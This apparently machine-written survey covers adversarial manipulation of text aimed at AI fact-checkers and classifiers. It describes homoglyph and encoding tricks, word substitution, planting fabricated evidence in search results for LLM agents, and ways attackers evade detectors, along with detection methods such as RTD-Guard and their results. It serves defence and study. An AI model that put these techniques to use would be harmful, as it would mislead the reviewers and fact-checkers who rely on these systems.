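# Detecting manipulated text and warning the people who review it

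## Manipulated evidence in AI-assisted review

Fact-checkers, content moderators, peer reviewers and code reviewers increasingly use AI systems that search, rank or classify text before a person reads it. The person still decides, but based on what the system presents. An adversary who wants a false claim to pass can therefore target the text the system reads as well as the reviewer's judgment. Researchers use the term "perturbation" for a change meant to make an AI system misread a text.

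Automated fact-checking is a convenient setting for studying manipulated evidence. The system has to cite the sentences it bases its verdict on, so anyone can compare the verdicts before and after someone tampers with those sentences.

### From claim to verdict

*Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2022) uses as an example the false claim that the music producer Murda Beatz's real name is Marshall Mathers, which is the rapper Eminem's real name. The claim comes from FEVER (Fact Extraction and Verification), a dataset of more than 185,000 claims that people wrote from Wikipedia, some true and some deliberately falsified.

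An evidence-based system first retrieves documents, here the Wikipedia page on Murda Beatz. It then ranks the sentences on those pages by relevance to the claim and keeps the top few (five in the system that Abdelnabi and Fritz attacked). One of these sentences introduces Shane Lee Lindstrom, "professionally known as Murda Beatz". A second model, the verifier, compares the claim with the selected sentences and outputs one of three verdicts: supported, refuted, or not enough information. In this case the verdict should be "refuted". Finally, the system shows the verdict and the selected sentences to a person, who can check whether the verdict follows from the sentences.

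That last step is the safeguard, but it is limited because the reviewer sees only the highest-ranked sentences. If the sentence with Lindstrom's name drops out of the top five, the verdict becomes "not enough information", and the screen doesn't show why.

### Four kinds of change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has perturbed so that a model gives a wrong output while people still read it as intended. In text, the perturbation can take four forms.

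The simplest manipulation is misspelling words by swapping, dropping or adding letters, or by replacing letters with digits. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 attacks, reports that typos and phonetic misspellings in claims were especially disruptive to both large language models and older fact-checking systems.

In word substitution, a program tries replacing words with near-synonyms until the model's output changes. In one of Abdelnabi and Fritz's examples, a sentence describing King James as "a major advocate of a single parliament" for England and Scotland became one describing him as "a broad activist of a single legislature" for Britain and Ireland. The new sentence is grammatical but oddly worded, and changing the place names also changed a fact.

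Rewriting replaces the whole sentence. A paraphrasing model turned the sentence about Lindstrom into "Murda Beatz is a hip hop record producer from Fort Erie, Ontario". The new sentence is fluent and true, but it omits the one fact the claim depends on.

Imperceptible perturbations are changes to a text's encoding that leave the displayed text the same, or nearly the same. A computer stores each character as a numeric code, and two different codes can produce the same shape on the screen, as with the homoglyphs Latin a and Cyrillic а. Other codes produce no shape, alter the order in which characters appear, or delete a neighbouring character. A person sees an ordinary sentence, but a language model processes the codes, which are split into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A word with a foreign character in it ends up as the wrong fragments or as a placeholder for "unknown".

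Some manipulations on this list don't produce adversarial examples in the strict sense, because they change what the text means to a human reader. Misspelling or re-encoding a sentence preserves its meaning, but rewriting it may remove or reverse its key fact, which misleads the person as well as the model. Abdelnabi and Fritz deliberately studied both kinds, since people running a real disinformation campaign have no reason to preserve the facts.

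### Hiding evidence and planting it

Abdelnabi and Fritz started from edits people had already made to Wikipedia by hand. Some editors had hidden evidence by deleting political scandals. Another edit planted evidence by changing the description of a medical procedure from "controversial" to "well documented and studied". Abdelnabi and Fritz call hiding evidence camouflaging. They asked whether software could hide and plant evidence automatically, and subtly enough to avoid the suspicion that an outright deletion would raise.

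The main target in the experiments was KGAT, a fact-checker that uses the language model BERT to rank sentences and a graph neural network to relate the selected sentences to one another and reach a verdict. The attacker never had access to KGAT's verifier and instead tuned the perturbations against a stand-in of a different design. The experiments tested the attack both with the altered sentence replacing the original in the evidence store and with it added alongside the original.

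| Condition | Accuracy on supported claims | Accuracy on refuted claims |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.0% | 71.2% |
| Imperceptibly changed sentences replace the originals | 39.7% | 50.3% |
| Imperceptibly changed sentences added beside the originals | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| Sentences rewritten to agree with the false claim replace the originals | not tested | 49.2% |
| Sentences rewritten to agree with the false claim added beside the originals | not tested | 51.2% |

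Replacement lowered the system's score on supported claims by almost fifty points, although a person reading the altered pages would not have noticed any change. With homoglyphs, about 84% of the verdicts that changed became "not enough information", as expected when evidence goes missing.

Adding the same sentences had almost no effect, probably because a perturbed copy tends to rank below the intact original in retrieval, so the original still reaches the verifier. To hide a fact, an attacker therefore has to edit or control the text that states it, and the attack fails if the system can find an untouched copy. Abdelnabi and Fritz present this as an observation about the attacks they tried, and acknowledge that a later attack might add text that outranks the original.

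An attacker can plant evidence without such control. The rewritten sentences did nearly as much damage when added alongside the originals as when they replaced them. When Abdelnabi and Fritz generated many rewrites and kept those that a stand-in verifier rated most supportive, accuracy on refuted claims fell to 38.4%, with all the genuine evidence still in the store. They suspect that the verifier responds to any sentence that agrees with the claim and gives little weight to sentences that contradict it. In a reverse experiment that fits this explanation, they planted counter-evidence against 150 true claims, and in many cases the verdict remained "supported" even where the refuting sentences outnumbered the supporting ones. FEVER's training data contain no conflicting evidence, so the model was not trained to weigh it.

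The size of these effects depends partly on the test bed. FEVER draws on a single source, and few sentences in it are relevant to any one claim, so a single edit can have a large effect. Accuracy across supported and refuted claims was 53.7% with one imperceptibly changed sentence per claim, compared with 45.0% with up to five. The encoding attack also depends on the vocabulary of the model it targets. Against a version of KGAT that uses RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, homoglyphs tuned on BERT reduced accuracy on supported claims from 91.5% to 60.6%, and to 49.7% when more changes per sentence were allowed.

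### The proposals of 2022

In their closing discussion, Abdelnabi and Fritz briefly consider defenses against altered text. They note that some hiding attacks leave artifacts, which are measurable traces in the text or in a model's response to it. A system that finds these artifacts could warn its user, even when the original wording is hard to recover. They are more hopeful about recovering text with imperceptible perturbations, because it still displays correctly. Optical character recognition (OCR) could read the sentence from its image, or a language model could take the image as input directly. They add that researchers should study whether the warnings work.

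Because the hiding attacks had to replace the original, they also advised that fact-checking systems draw on diverse, independent sources, so that a single campaign would be less likely to mislead the systems. To counter planted evidence, they proposed weighing the sentences that support a claim against those that oppose it, and checking the other details in each sentence. Checking the details might help because generated sentences can contradict one another. In three that they generated, Columbia Pictures, not Fox 2000 Pictures, had released the film *Soul Food*, but the year given was 2012 in one, 2009 in another and 2004 in the third.

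The researchers expected their attacks to mislead fact-checkers or leave them without a verdict, but they did not measure the effect on people and said they had left that test for later work. Such a study would have to manipulate evidence realistically but ethically, choose suitable topics, find a way to measure what participants believe, and control for their prior knowledge and experience. The fall from 89.0% to 39.7% therefore describes only the automated system. A reviewer who gets "not enough information" and opens the Wikipedia page would find the re-encoded sentence there, still legible. The experiment cannot show how many reviewers would open the page, or whether a warning would make more of them do it.

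A detector typically gives each text a score and flags those above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of manipulated texts it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean texts it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both. AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen manipulated text scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The share of warnings that are correct also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all incoming texts that are manipulated. Suppose the base rate is one in a thousand, the true positive rate is 90% and the false positive rate is 5%. Out of 100,000 texts, the detector flags 90 of the 100 manipulated ones and 4,995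 of the clean ones, so fewer than 2% of its warnings are correct.

### Fact-checking systems since then

The software has changed a good deal since KGAT. AVeriTeC is now a common benchmark, with real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, evidence from the web, and a fourth verdict for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. Many newer systems are agents, in which a large language model decides what to search for. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. InFact splits a claim into sub-questions and searches for an answer to each, while DEFAME plans its searches in rounds and adjusts them as evidence comes in. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) still treats DEFAME as the best system that needs no additional training.

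Finding evidence remains the weak step in automated fact-checking, even when nobody interferes. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on four datasets and found that accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points when the models were given evidence marked by human annotators instead of search results. The 2025 AVeriTeC contest credited a correct verdict only if the evidence behind it was good enough (*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, 2025), and the winning entry scored 0.33 (*AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, 2025). The contest allowed only open models and about a minute per claim, so better systems exist. A verdict of "not enough evidence" usually has an innocent cause, so a reviewer can mistake the effect of a hidden sentence for an ordinary search failure.

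Planted evidence still misleads many of the newer systems. He et al. added fabricated passages equal to 1% of the evidence store, or about eight per claim, and reversed 42.4% of the verdicts that DEFAME had got right and 46.0% of those that InFact had. Both systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested stronger models on an invented web of 15,476 articles. One false article at the top of the first search results cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%, although the true articles were still available. GPT-5 hardly searched more, averaging 6.61 tool calls per question with the false article and 6.45 without it. A small sample of people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it.

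The choice of model makes a large difference, however. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models manipulated search results and asked them to recommend products or services. The attacks never succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 but succeeded in 31.4% of cases against Gemini 3 Flash. Attacks using several fake sources that appeared to agree succeeded 24.8% of the time on average, and those using a fake authority cited by other fake pages succeeded 37.2% of the time. Text hidden in a page's code, including invisible characters, almost never worked. But this hidden text added a message for the model, whereas the imperceptible changes of 2022 hid a fact from it, so the results don't show that hiding evidence no longer works.

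Shah's experiment in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) is closer to the replacement condition of 2022. With intact evidence, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, correctly rejected 80.00% of false English claims. That rate fell to 22.11% when Shah altered details in 40% of the most relevant sentences, and to 16.84% at 70%. Deleting relevant sentences at the 40% level reduced it to 55.79%. Altering details therefore did more harm than deleting sentences, at least for small models and false claims.

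Defences against manipulated evidence have not kept up with the attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) mixed fluent machine-written falsehoods into the evidence a verifier learns from. When false sentences made up 3.1% to 7.4% of the collection, the verifier lost up to 46.9% of its F1 score, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. RAGDefender, a filter with a reported detection rate of 94% against an earlier style of attack, caught 27% to 38% of these sentences, while a new filter the researchers built for the purpose caught 70% to 86%. A detector's published rate holds for the attacks it was designed to catch, but not necessarily for others. One way to test more broadly is the benchmark in *GPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which varies the share and type of poisoned evidence while keeping the claim and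 the correct verdict fixed.

All these experiments give the attacker control over some of the evidence. *DECEIVE-AFC* (2026) objects that such control is hard to get when a system runs a new search of the open web for every claim. The objection is strong against attacks that replace existing evidence, since few attackers can edit a newspaper's archive. It is weaker against attacks that plant new evidence, because anyone can publish a page, though it is uncertain how often that page would rank high enough to be retrieved. *Attacks by Content* (2025) points to a framework that can keep a model's answers robust as long as there are fewer planted passages than retrieved ones. The agents in Shah and Ozgur's tests had no such protection, and one false result among ten was enough to mislead them.

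Liu and colleagues counted 13 attacks on evidence and found defences against two of them, flooding the search with irrelevant pages and leaving out details. Neither involves imperceptible perturbations. They noted that hardly anyone had examined whether a human reader would notice such attacks. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) still lists auditable verification systems with a person in the loop among the field's open challenges.

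## Traces left by word substitution

Most research on detecting swapped words concerns text classifiers, models that do things like label film reviews as positive or negative or sort news items by topic. Querying a classifier thousands of times takes little compute, which makes it a convenient target for experiments. The verifier in a fact-checking system is also a classifier, but it assigns a verdict by comparing a claim with its evidence. The experiments in this section all use single texts, so their results may not fully apply to evidence.

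An attacking program typically ranks the words of a text by how much each one affects the classifier's verdict. It tries substitutes for the most important words, keeps those that lower the classifier's confidence, and stops when the verdict changes. In *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) ran several attacks on a BERT classifier for IMDB film reviews. TextFooler, a common attack from 2020, averaged 558 queries to the classifier per review, and PWWS, from 2019, averaged 1,681.

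Such a search leaves artifacts for several reasons. The candidate lists contain more rare words than common ones. The program keeps a substitute because of its effect on the classifier, which has little to do with how well the word fits the sentence. A reader and the classifier assign the finished text to different classes, so its representation inside the classifier tends to be unusual. Because the search stops as soon as the predicted class changes, the wrong prediction often depends on a few words and has a narrow margin.

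The detectors built on each of these artifacts date from 2020 to 2023 and are now mostly of historical interest. RTD-Guard, published in March 2026, combines two of the older ideas, poor fit and fragile verdicts.

### Rarer words

*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) compares how often original words and their substitutes occurred in the classifier's training data. In IMDB reviews altered by PWWS, the natural logarithm of the frequency averaged 6.9 for the originals and 4.4 for the substitutes, so the originals were about twelve times as common (e^2.5 ≈ 12). Excluding the substitutes that never occurred in the training data, the originals were still almost seven times as common.

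The gap was even wider, 7.6 against 3.4, when a program replaced random words with random synonyms, without any search. The rarity therefore seems to come more from the synonym lists than from the attack. A word used in a review is probably common, and most of its synonyms are less common. A human writer with a thesaurus would leave the same trace, so rare words alone are weak evidence of manipulation.

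Mozes and colleagues' detector, frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS), therefore adds a second condition. It replaces every word below a frequency limit with its most frequent near-synonym and runs the classifier again. If the classifier's confidence in its first prediction falls by more than a set amount, FGWS flags the text.

In one example, the classifier rated "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" positive with 99.9% confidence. The PWWS attack replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous", which changed the rating to negative with 56.3% confidence. The FGWS detector happened to change both words back to the originals, restoring the positive rating at 99.9%. On IMDB reviews, FGWS caught 76.4% of the successful PWWS attacks and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the clean texts. On SST-2, a set of short sentences from film reviews, it caught 65.6% and wrongly flagged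 11.4%.

### Words that do not fit

Substitutes as odd as "odoriferous" are common. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examined 26,600 swaps that PWWS had made in news items. Only 20.2% of the substitutes were synonyms of the original word in the sense the sentence required, while 75.4% were synonyms of a different sense. WordNet, the lexical database from which PWWS takes its substitutes, lists both "commend" and "urge" for "recommend". In "I highly recommend it", "commend" would preserve the meaning, but "urge" belongs to a different sense.

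Other attacks choose replacement words from even worse lists. TextFooler looks for words with similar vectors, which are sets of numbers that represent how people use a word. BAE, also from 2020, takes its candidates from BERT's predictions. When Chiang and Lee collected the 30 best candidates for each word, an average of 0.22 candidates from word vectors and 0.14 from BERT were synonyms for the word in the sense used.

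Attack programs filter their candidate substitutions, but the filters miss a lot. One common filter compares sentence vectors from before and after the swap. Chiang and Lee found that sentences altered with antonyms scored about as close to the original as those altered with synonyms. In another test, they deliberately introduced errors into an average of 4.37 verbs per text, and a grammar checker used by one of the attacks reported only 0.97 errors per text.

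Many "adversarial examples" in this literature therefore do not meet the definition, because a person would no longer read them as intended. A detector can score well on these texts by picking up clumsy wording that a more careful attacker would avoid.

The simplest way to look for clumsy wording is to measure perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text badly. It is the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives each word based on the words before it. Yoo and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, a model from 2019, at a threshold that flags 10% of clean texts. It caught 48.7% of the IMDB reviews altered by TextFooler but only 27.0% of those altered by BAE. BAE's substitutes come from a language model, so another language model is less likely to give them low probabilities. Perplexity is also an average, so a few odd words barely change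 it in a 160-word review.

*Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that hides one word at a time, has the model RoBERTa propose three replacements, and runs the classifier on each resulting text. The score is the share of these texts that get the same label as the input text. Clean texts score close to 1 because a likely replacement seldom changes the topic. In an altered text, RoBERTa tends to replace the ill-fitting word with a more natural one, and the label often reverts to that of the unaltered text.

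On a balanced set of clean and altered news items, this detector was right in 95.9% of cases for PWWS and 98.3% for TextFooler. On SST-2, whose texts average about 20 words, its accuracy against TextFooler was 90.1%. The method requires many queries, three per word, so a 43-word news item takes about 130. When Zhang and colleagues left the gaps empty instead of filling them with RoBERTa's proposals, the scores fell by only one to five percentage points, so most of the signal comes from hiding the word and the proposals improve it a little.

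### Unusual internal features

Just before a BERT classifier gives its verdict, it represents the text as 768 numbers, called features. Yoo and colleagues reasoned that an altered text would have features unlike those of ordinary texts in the class it ends up in. Their detector, robust density estimation (RDE), models the features of the training texts in each class k as a normal distribution with mean μ_k and covariance matrix Σ_k. The density of a new text with features z is then proportional to

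exp(−½ (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (z − μ_k)),

where k is the class that the classifier chose. The farther a text lies from the centre of its class, the lower its density, with distance scaled by how much the training texts vary in each direction. RDE flags texts with a low density.

Σ_k is hard to estimate. The training texts hardly vary in some of the 768 dimensions, so its smallest eigenvalues were around 10⁻¹², and inverting such a matrix can greatly magnify small errors. RDE therefore compresses the features to 100 dimensions, keeping those in which the training texts differ most. It then estimates the mean and covariance from the most tightly packed subset of the training texts, so that outliers do not distort them. On Yelp restaurant reviews altered by TextFooler, the two steps together raised the AUC from 0.665 to 0.964.

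RDE needs no examples of attacks, which helps when nobody knows what the next attack will look like. But it needs the classifier's features and training texts, and people who use a commercial model over the internet usually have neither.

### Verdicts that rest on a few words

Hiding one word can undo an attack that changed several, because the attack's search chose the substitutes to work together. Wang, Xiong and He (2021) demonstrated this in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* by randomly masking 40% of the words in news items. The classifier still identified the topic of more than 90% of the unaltered items correctly. It had misclassified all of the altered items before masking, but classified about half of them correctly afterward.

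Masking destroys meaning as well, so their detector swaps words instead. It makes 25 copies of a text and, in each copy of a news item, replaces 60% of the words with random near-synonyms, leaving the most frequent words unchanged. It then adds up the classifier's scores for each class over all the copies, and flags the text if the class with the highest total differs from the classifier's prediction for the text itself. The copies can be poor English. In one, "puts users at risk" became "blue users at risk", but the totals still gave the right topic. With a BERT news classifier, the method reached an F1 score of 96.2% on TextFooler attacks and 88.8% on PWWS attacks, and the classifier's accuracy on clean texts fell only from 94.9% to 94.6%.

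Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, measured fragility word by word. Their method, word-level differential reaction (WDR), replaces one word with a placeholder and computes a margin, which is the classifier's score for the class it originally predicted minus its highest score for any other class. A negative margin means the predicted class has changed. In the example below, an attack changed "worst trash" to "tough trash" and "sick joke" to "silly joke", and the classifier then classified a scathing review as positive.

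| Word removed (original / altered review) | Margin, original review | Margin, altered review |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| worst / tough | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| sick / silly | 6.76 | −2.75 |
| absolutely | 6.86 | 0.79 |
| realized | 6.89 | 2.43 |

The original review stays negative even without "worst", its most important word. Removing either substitute from the altered review restores the correct verdict. Even removing "absolutely", which the attack had not changed, shrinks the margin considerably.

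A second model learns from the sorted margins to tell clean texts from altered ones. After training on PWWS attacks on IMDB reviews, it had an F1 score of 92.1%, and it reached 88.0% on BAE without retraining. Its scores were much lower on short Rotten Tomatoes reviews, between 68.5% and 74.1%. In a short review, a single word may determine the classification even when nobody has altered the text.

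The headline scores also understate how much the threshold matters. Mosca and colleagues lowered it until the detector caught 98.4% of the altered texts, up from 95.2%, and described the loss in precision and F1 as small. But the false positive rate rose from 10.5% to 17.7%, which means many more false alarms where most incoming texts are clean.

WDR needs one query per word, while GradMask, another detector from 2022, needs only two in total because it uses the classifier's gradients to estimate which words matter most. A gradient measures how strongly the output would respond to a small change in the input. GradMask masks the one or two most important words and checks whether the classifier's confidence changes. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most important words in an altered text are often the substitutes, but in a clean text they are the words that carry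 the meaning, such as "worst" in a bad review. Masking more words therefore raises more false alarms on clean texts.

### How RTD-Guard works

RTD-Guard also masks words and measures the classifier's confidence, but it chooses the words by how suspicious they look rather than how important they are. It finds them with the discriminator from ELECTRA, a 2020 language model. During ELECTRA's training, a generator network replaced some of the tokens in a text with plausible alternatives, and the discriminator, a second network, learned to judge whether each token was original or replaced. This task is called replaced token detection, which gives RTD-Guard its name. A word-substitution attack also replaces tokens, though for a different purpose. Zhu and colleagues use the discriminator as it is, without training it on any attacks.

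The discriminator gives each token a probability of being a replacement. RTD-Guard masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities and queries the classifier twice, once with the original input x and once with the masked version x^m. If c is the classifier's verdict on the original input and f(·)_c its confidence in that verdict, the detection score is

S = (f(x)_c − f(x^m)_c)².

RTD-Guard flags the text if S exceeds 0.09, which happens exactly when the confidence has moved by more than 0.3 in either direction. Squaring the difference therefore does not affect which texts it flags.

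In one news item, police in Wiltshire, an English county, warned about phishing after someone targeted their "fraud squad chief". The classifier labelled the item science and technology with a confidence of 0.97. After an attack changed the three words to "hoax battalion leiter", the classifier chose world news with a confidence of 0.54. RTD-Guard masked tokens including "hoax", "battalion" and the first part of "leiter", along with the harmless word "chief" in the headline. The classifier then returned to science and technology at 0.96. Confidence in the wrong label, world news, had fallen from 0.54 to at most 0.04, a drop of at least 0.50. The score was therefore at least 0.25, well above the threshold.

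The detector doesn't have to find every substitute. In a report on an Olympic cycling race, an attack had changed eleven words, and the classifier labeled the text science and technology with a confidence of 0.63. RTD-Guard masked five of the eleven. Odd phrases such as "gold decorating" and "routing bicycles" stayed in the text, but the classifier still returned to sports, with a confidence of 0.98. Since at most 0.02 remained for science and technology, the score was at least 0.37. This fits Wang and colleagues' earlier observation that the substitutes depend on one another.

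Identifying the suspicious words seems to matter more than how they are then treated. Instead of masking the suspicious tokens, Zhu and colleagues tried deleting them, replacing them with a marker for unknown words, and filling the gaps with new words. On news items altered by BAE, these variants caught between 95.2% and 97.1% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 10%, compared with 98.1% for masking. The quality of the discriminator made a larger difference. A version with 14 million parameters, instead of the standard 335 million, caught 90.9%.

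### Results on a shared benchmark

Zhu and colleagues compared RTD-Guard with older detectors on a benchmark that Yoo and colleagues released in 2022. They used three of its datasets: AG-News (news items in four topics, with a median length of 44 words), IMDB reviews (median 161 words) and Yelp reviews (median 152 words). The classifier was a version of BERT. The four attacks were TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TF-adj, a variant of TextFooler with stricter rules on similarity and grammar. The table gives the true positive rate, in percent, at a false positive rate of 10%.

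| Detector | AG-News, TextFooler | AG-News, PWWS | AG-News, BAE | AG-News, TF-adj | IMDB, BAE | Yelp, BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 69.5 | 66.2 | 23.0 | 31.4 | 23.7 | 17.8 |
| FGWS | 82.4 | 91.0 | 65.0 | 64.1 | 62.1 | 62.4 |
| RDE | 95.8 | 89.7 | 89.6 | 92.2 | 93.1 | 90.4 |
| GradMask | 95.4 | 90.9 | 90.6 | 99.0 | 92.3 | 96.7 |
| WDR | 96.5 | 94.2 | 91.4 | 94.1 | 95.9 | 96.6 |
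| RTD-Guard | 97.5 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 100 | 98.0 | 98.9 |

The detectors differ most clearly on BAE. Its substitutes are neither especially rare nor especially improbable under a language model, so FGWS and perplexity miss many of them. Performance drops much less for the detectors that test whether the verdict changes easily. RTD-Guard led or tied for the lead in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and attack. The exception was TF-adj on IMDB, where it caught 96.3% and RDE caught 98.7%.

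RTD-Guard's lead over RDE may be smaller than the table suggests. Yoo and colleagues, who developed RDE, tested it on the same benchmark and reported that it caught 96.6% of BAE's attacks on AG-News and 97.1% of those on Yelp. Those figures would put RTD-Guard ahead by less than two percentage points on each dataset. The two teams may have drawn different samples or configured RDE differently.

RTD-Guard's clearest advantage is how little it needs. The next table shows what each detector requires from the classifier. Zhu and colleagues measured the times for 2,444 news items on one graphics card. The classifier alone took 8.9 seconds.

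| Detector | What it needs | Queries per text | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | a separate language model | none | 123.1 s |
| FGWS | confidence, word counts from the training data | 2 | 78.3 s |
| RDE | internal features, training texts | 1 | 63.9 s |
| GradMask | gradients | 2 | 168.3 s |
| WDR | class scores, attacked texts to train on | about 1 per word | 384.1 s |
| Masked-language-model detection | verdicts, attacked texts to set the threshold | about 3 per word | not measured |
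| Randomized substitution and vote | class scores | 26 | not measured |
| RTD-Guard | confidence, the ELECTRA discriminator | 2 | 35.3 s |

Even WDR, at about 0.16 seconds per text, is fast enough for a small classifier. But the number of queries becomes a serious constraint when the target is a fact-checking agent that takes a minute per claim. Testing a 43-word passage one word at a time would then take over 40 minutes, unless the agent could repeat only its final step.

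### Beyond the benchmark

Zhu and colleagues argue that RTD-Guard should work against many attacks and on many models, because it looks for irregularities in the text and needs no knowledge of the attack or the model. The design supports the claim about attacks, since the discriminator was not exposed to any attack before the test. However, the tests covered only four attacks, all from 2019 or 2020 and all swapping single words, and used only English texts and one target model, BERT. The older detectors have been tested on somewhat more variety. WDR, trained on attacks against one small transformer, reached F1 scores of about 84% on two older kinds of neural network. Zhang and colleagues' detector also worked on misspellings, with an accuracy of 93.8% to 95.0% on news items.

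Length is a bigger problem for evidence, which is often a single sentence. Yoo and colleagues' benchmark also includes SST-2, whose texts have a median length of 16 words, and every detector they tried did badly on it. RDE caught 48.0% of BAE attacks and FGWS caught 34.7%. Zhu and colleagues left this dataset out. Masking five tokens would hide almost a third of such a text and might well make a clean sentence lose its meaning.

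Rare names could cause a similar problem. According to Zhu and colleagues, the least natural tokens in a clean text are typically proper names, rare terms and connecting words. Masking them does little harm for recognizing a topic or sentiment, because other words carry that information, but a fact-checking verdict can depend entirely on a name. The decisive words in the sentence that refutes the claim about Murda Beatz are "Shane Lee Lindstrom". If RTD-Guard masked them, the verdict could change from "refuted" to "not enough information", and the detector would flag an untouched sentence. The benchmark doesn't test for this, but it would be easy to check on FEVER.

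The benchmark also leaves out attacks that failed to flip the verdict, which are common. Against the BERT classifier for AG-News, BAE succeeded in 14% of its attempts and TF-adj in 5%. When Yoo and colleagues included the failures, RDE's performance against these two attacks dropped sharply. A failed attack leaves the verdict unchanged, but a moderator may still want to know about the attempt. Some failed attacks are nearly identical to the clean text, so no detector could be expected to find them.

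When attacks rarely succeed, altered texts also make up a smaller share of the texts a detector checks. In a second test, Yoo and colleagues set the share of altered texts according to the attacks' success rates. With TF-adj on AG-News, RDE still caught 96.6% of the altered texts, but its F1 score fell to 47.4%, from 95.4% on a balanced set. The false positive rate was 10% in both tests, but clean texts far outnumbered altered ones in the second, so most of the warnings were false.

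RTD-Guard also needs a discriminator trained on the language of the text, and Zhu and colleagues warn that it does not yet work reliably across languages. It does not suit every manipulation that Abdelnabi and Fritz studied, because a paraphrasing model that rewrites a whole sentence produces fluent text with no isolated replacements for the discriminator to find.

### Attackers who know the detector

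An attacker who knows which trace a detector looks for can try to avoid leaving it. Yoo and colleagues note that in image recognition, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that even partial knowledge of a detector can be enough to defeat it. There is less evidence for text, and it is more mixed.

FGWS is the clearest failure. Mozes and colleagues tried limiting attacks to substitutes as frequent as the original words. This left fewer candidates and made the attacks much weaker, which suggested that attackers who avoided rare words would be much less effective. Wang and colleagues then gave attackers access to the detector itself, in tests of an older classifier on AG-News. Without any defence, the classifier's accuracy under attack was at most 43.6%. FGWS raised it to between 75.8% and 80.0% when the attackers didn't know about the detector, but accuracy was only 42.7% to 50.9% when they did.

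Wang and colleagues' own method, which votes over random swaps, held up much better, at 81.4% to 89.4%. They suggest that randomness makes the attacker's search harder, since the same text can get a different response each time. But they tested only existing attacks on this one classifier, and an attack that averaged over repeated queries might do better.

RDE falls in between. Yoo and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows that the detector looks for unusual features. The attack continues after the verdict flips, until the classifier is more than 90% confident in the wrong class, which moves the text closer to ordinary members of that class. When TextFooler attacked a RoBERTa classifier this way, RDE's AUC fell from 0.986 to 0.929. Adjusting the classifier with 80 previously detected examples raised the AUC to 0.945.

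The stronger attack needed 786 queries per text instead of 625, changed more words, and was slightly easier for FGWS and perplexity to detect. An attacker with full access to the classifier could evade RDE altogether, but only with texts that had more grammatical errors and strayed further from the original meaning. This is a reason to run detectors together that look for different traces.

There is less evidence on how the other detectors perform against informed attackers. Mosca and colleagues left the question to future work. Zhang and colleagues argue that such attackers would struggle against a masked language model, because a text natural enough to pass the detector would be hard to make adversarial, but they did not test this. Zhu and colleagues did not test RTD-Guard against informed attackers either. Its discriminator is public, so an attacker could run it to see which substitutes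 look suspicious. How much that would help is unknown. The attacker would still need words that both look natural and change the verdict, and the discriminator was trained to spot replacements that a language model had chosen to be plausible.

*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) assumes that attackers know the details of the system, because code is often public and security should not depend on secrecy. One of its attacks has a large language model rephrase parts of a text and then searches for a combination of edits that misleads the classifier. The study is about recognizing harmful posts, not detecting whether they were altered. But edits from a large language model should fit their context better than most WordNet synonyms, which would weaken the traces that FGWS and perplexity rely on. The classifier's verdict might still be fragile, as long as the search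 stops soon after the verdict flips.

*RedHerring Attack* (2025) examines the detector's reliability. In its scenario, a classifier screens posts on a website, a detector double-checks those that pass, and a human moderator reviews whatever the detector flags, along with the labels from both systems. The attacker can query both systems and see the probabilities each returns. The attacker can therefore target the detector's output as well as the classifier's, and so try to change what the moderator sees.

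## Why substituted or rewritten words are hard to restore

Substituted words are harder to restore than altered character codes because the original words no longer appear in the text. The FGWS detector replaces rare words with common synonyms, which often restores the classifier's correct verdict. But the resulting text can differ greatly from the original, so it isn't a reliable repair to show the reviewer.

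### Verdict, meaning and wording

A repair can aim to restore the model's correct verdict, the meaning of the text, or its exact wording. In an example from Mozes and colleagues, a RoBERTa classifier rated the film review "first good then bothersome" negative, with 74.5% confidence. An attack changed "bothersome" to "galling", and the rating became positive. FGWS then changed "galling" to "annoying", and the rating returned to negative, with 91.3% confidence. This repair restored the correct verdict and roughly the original meaning, but not the original word.

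Nothing in "first good then galling" identifies the original word. "Bothersome", "annoying", "irritating" and "tiresome" all fit, and so does "galling" itself, in case nobody changed the text. Bayes' rule shows what a repair program has to go on:

P(original | altered) ∝ P(altered | original) × P(original)

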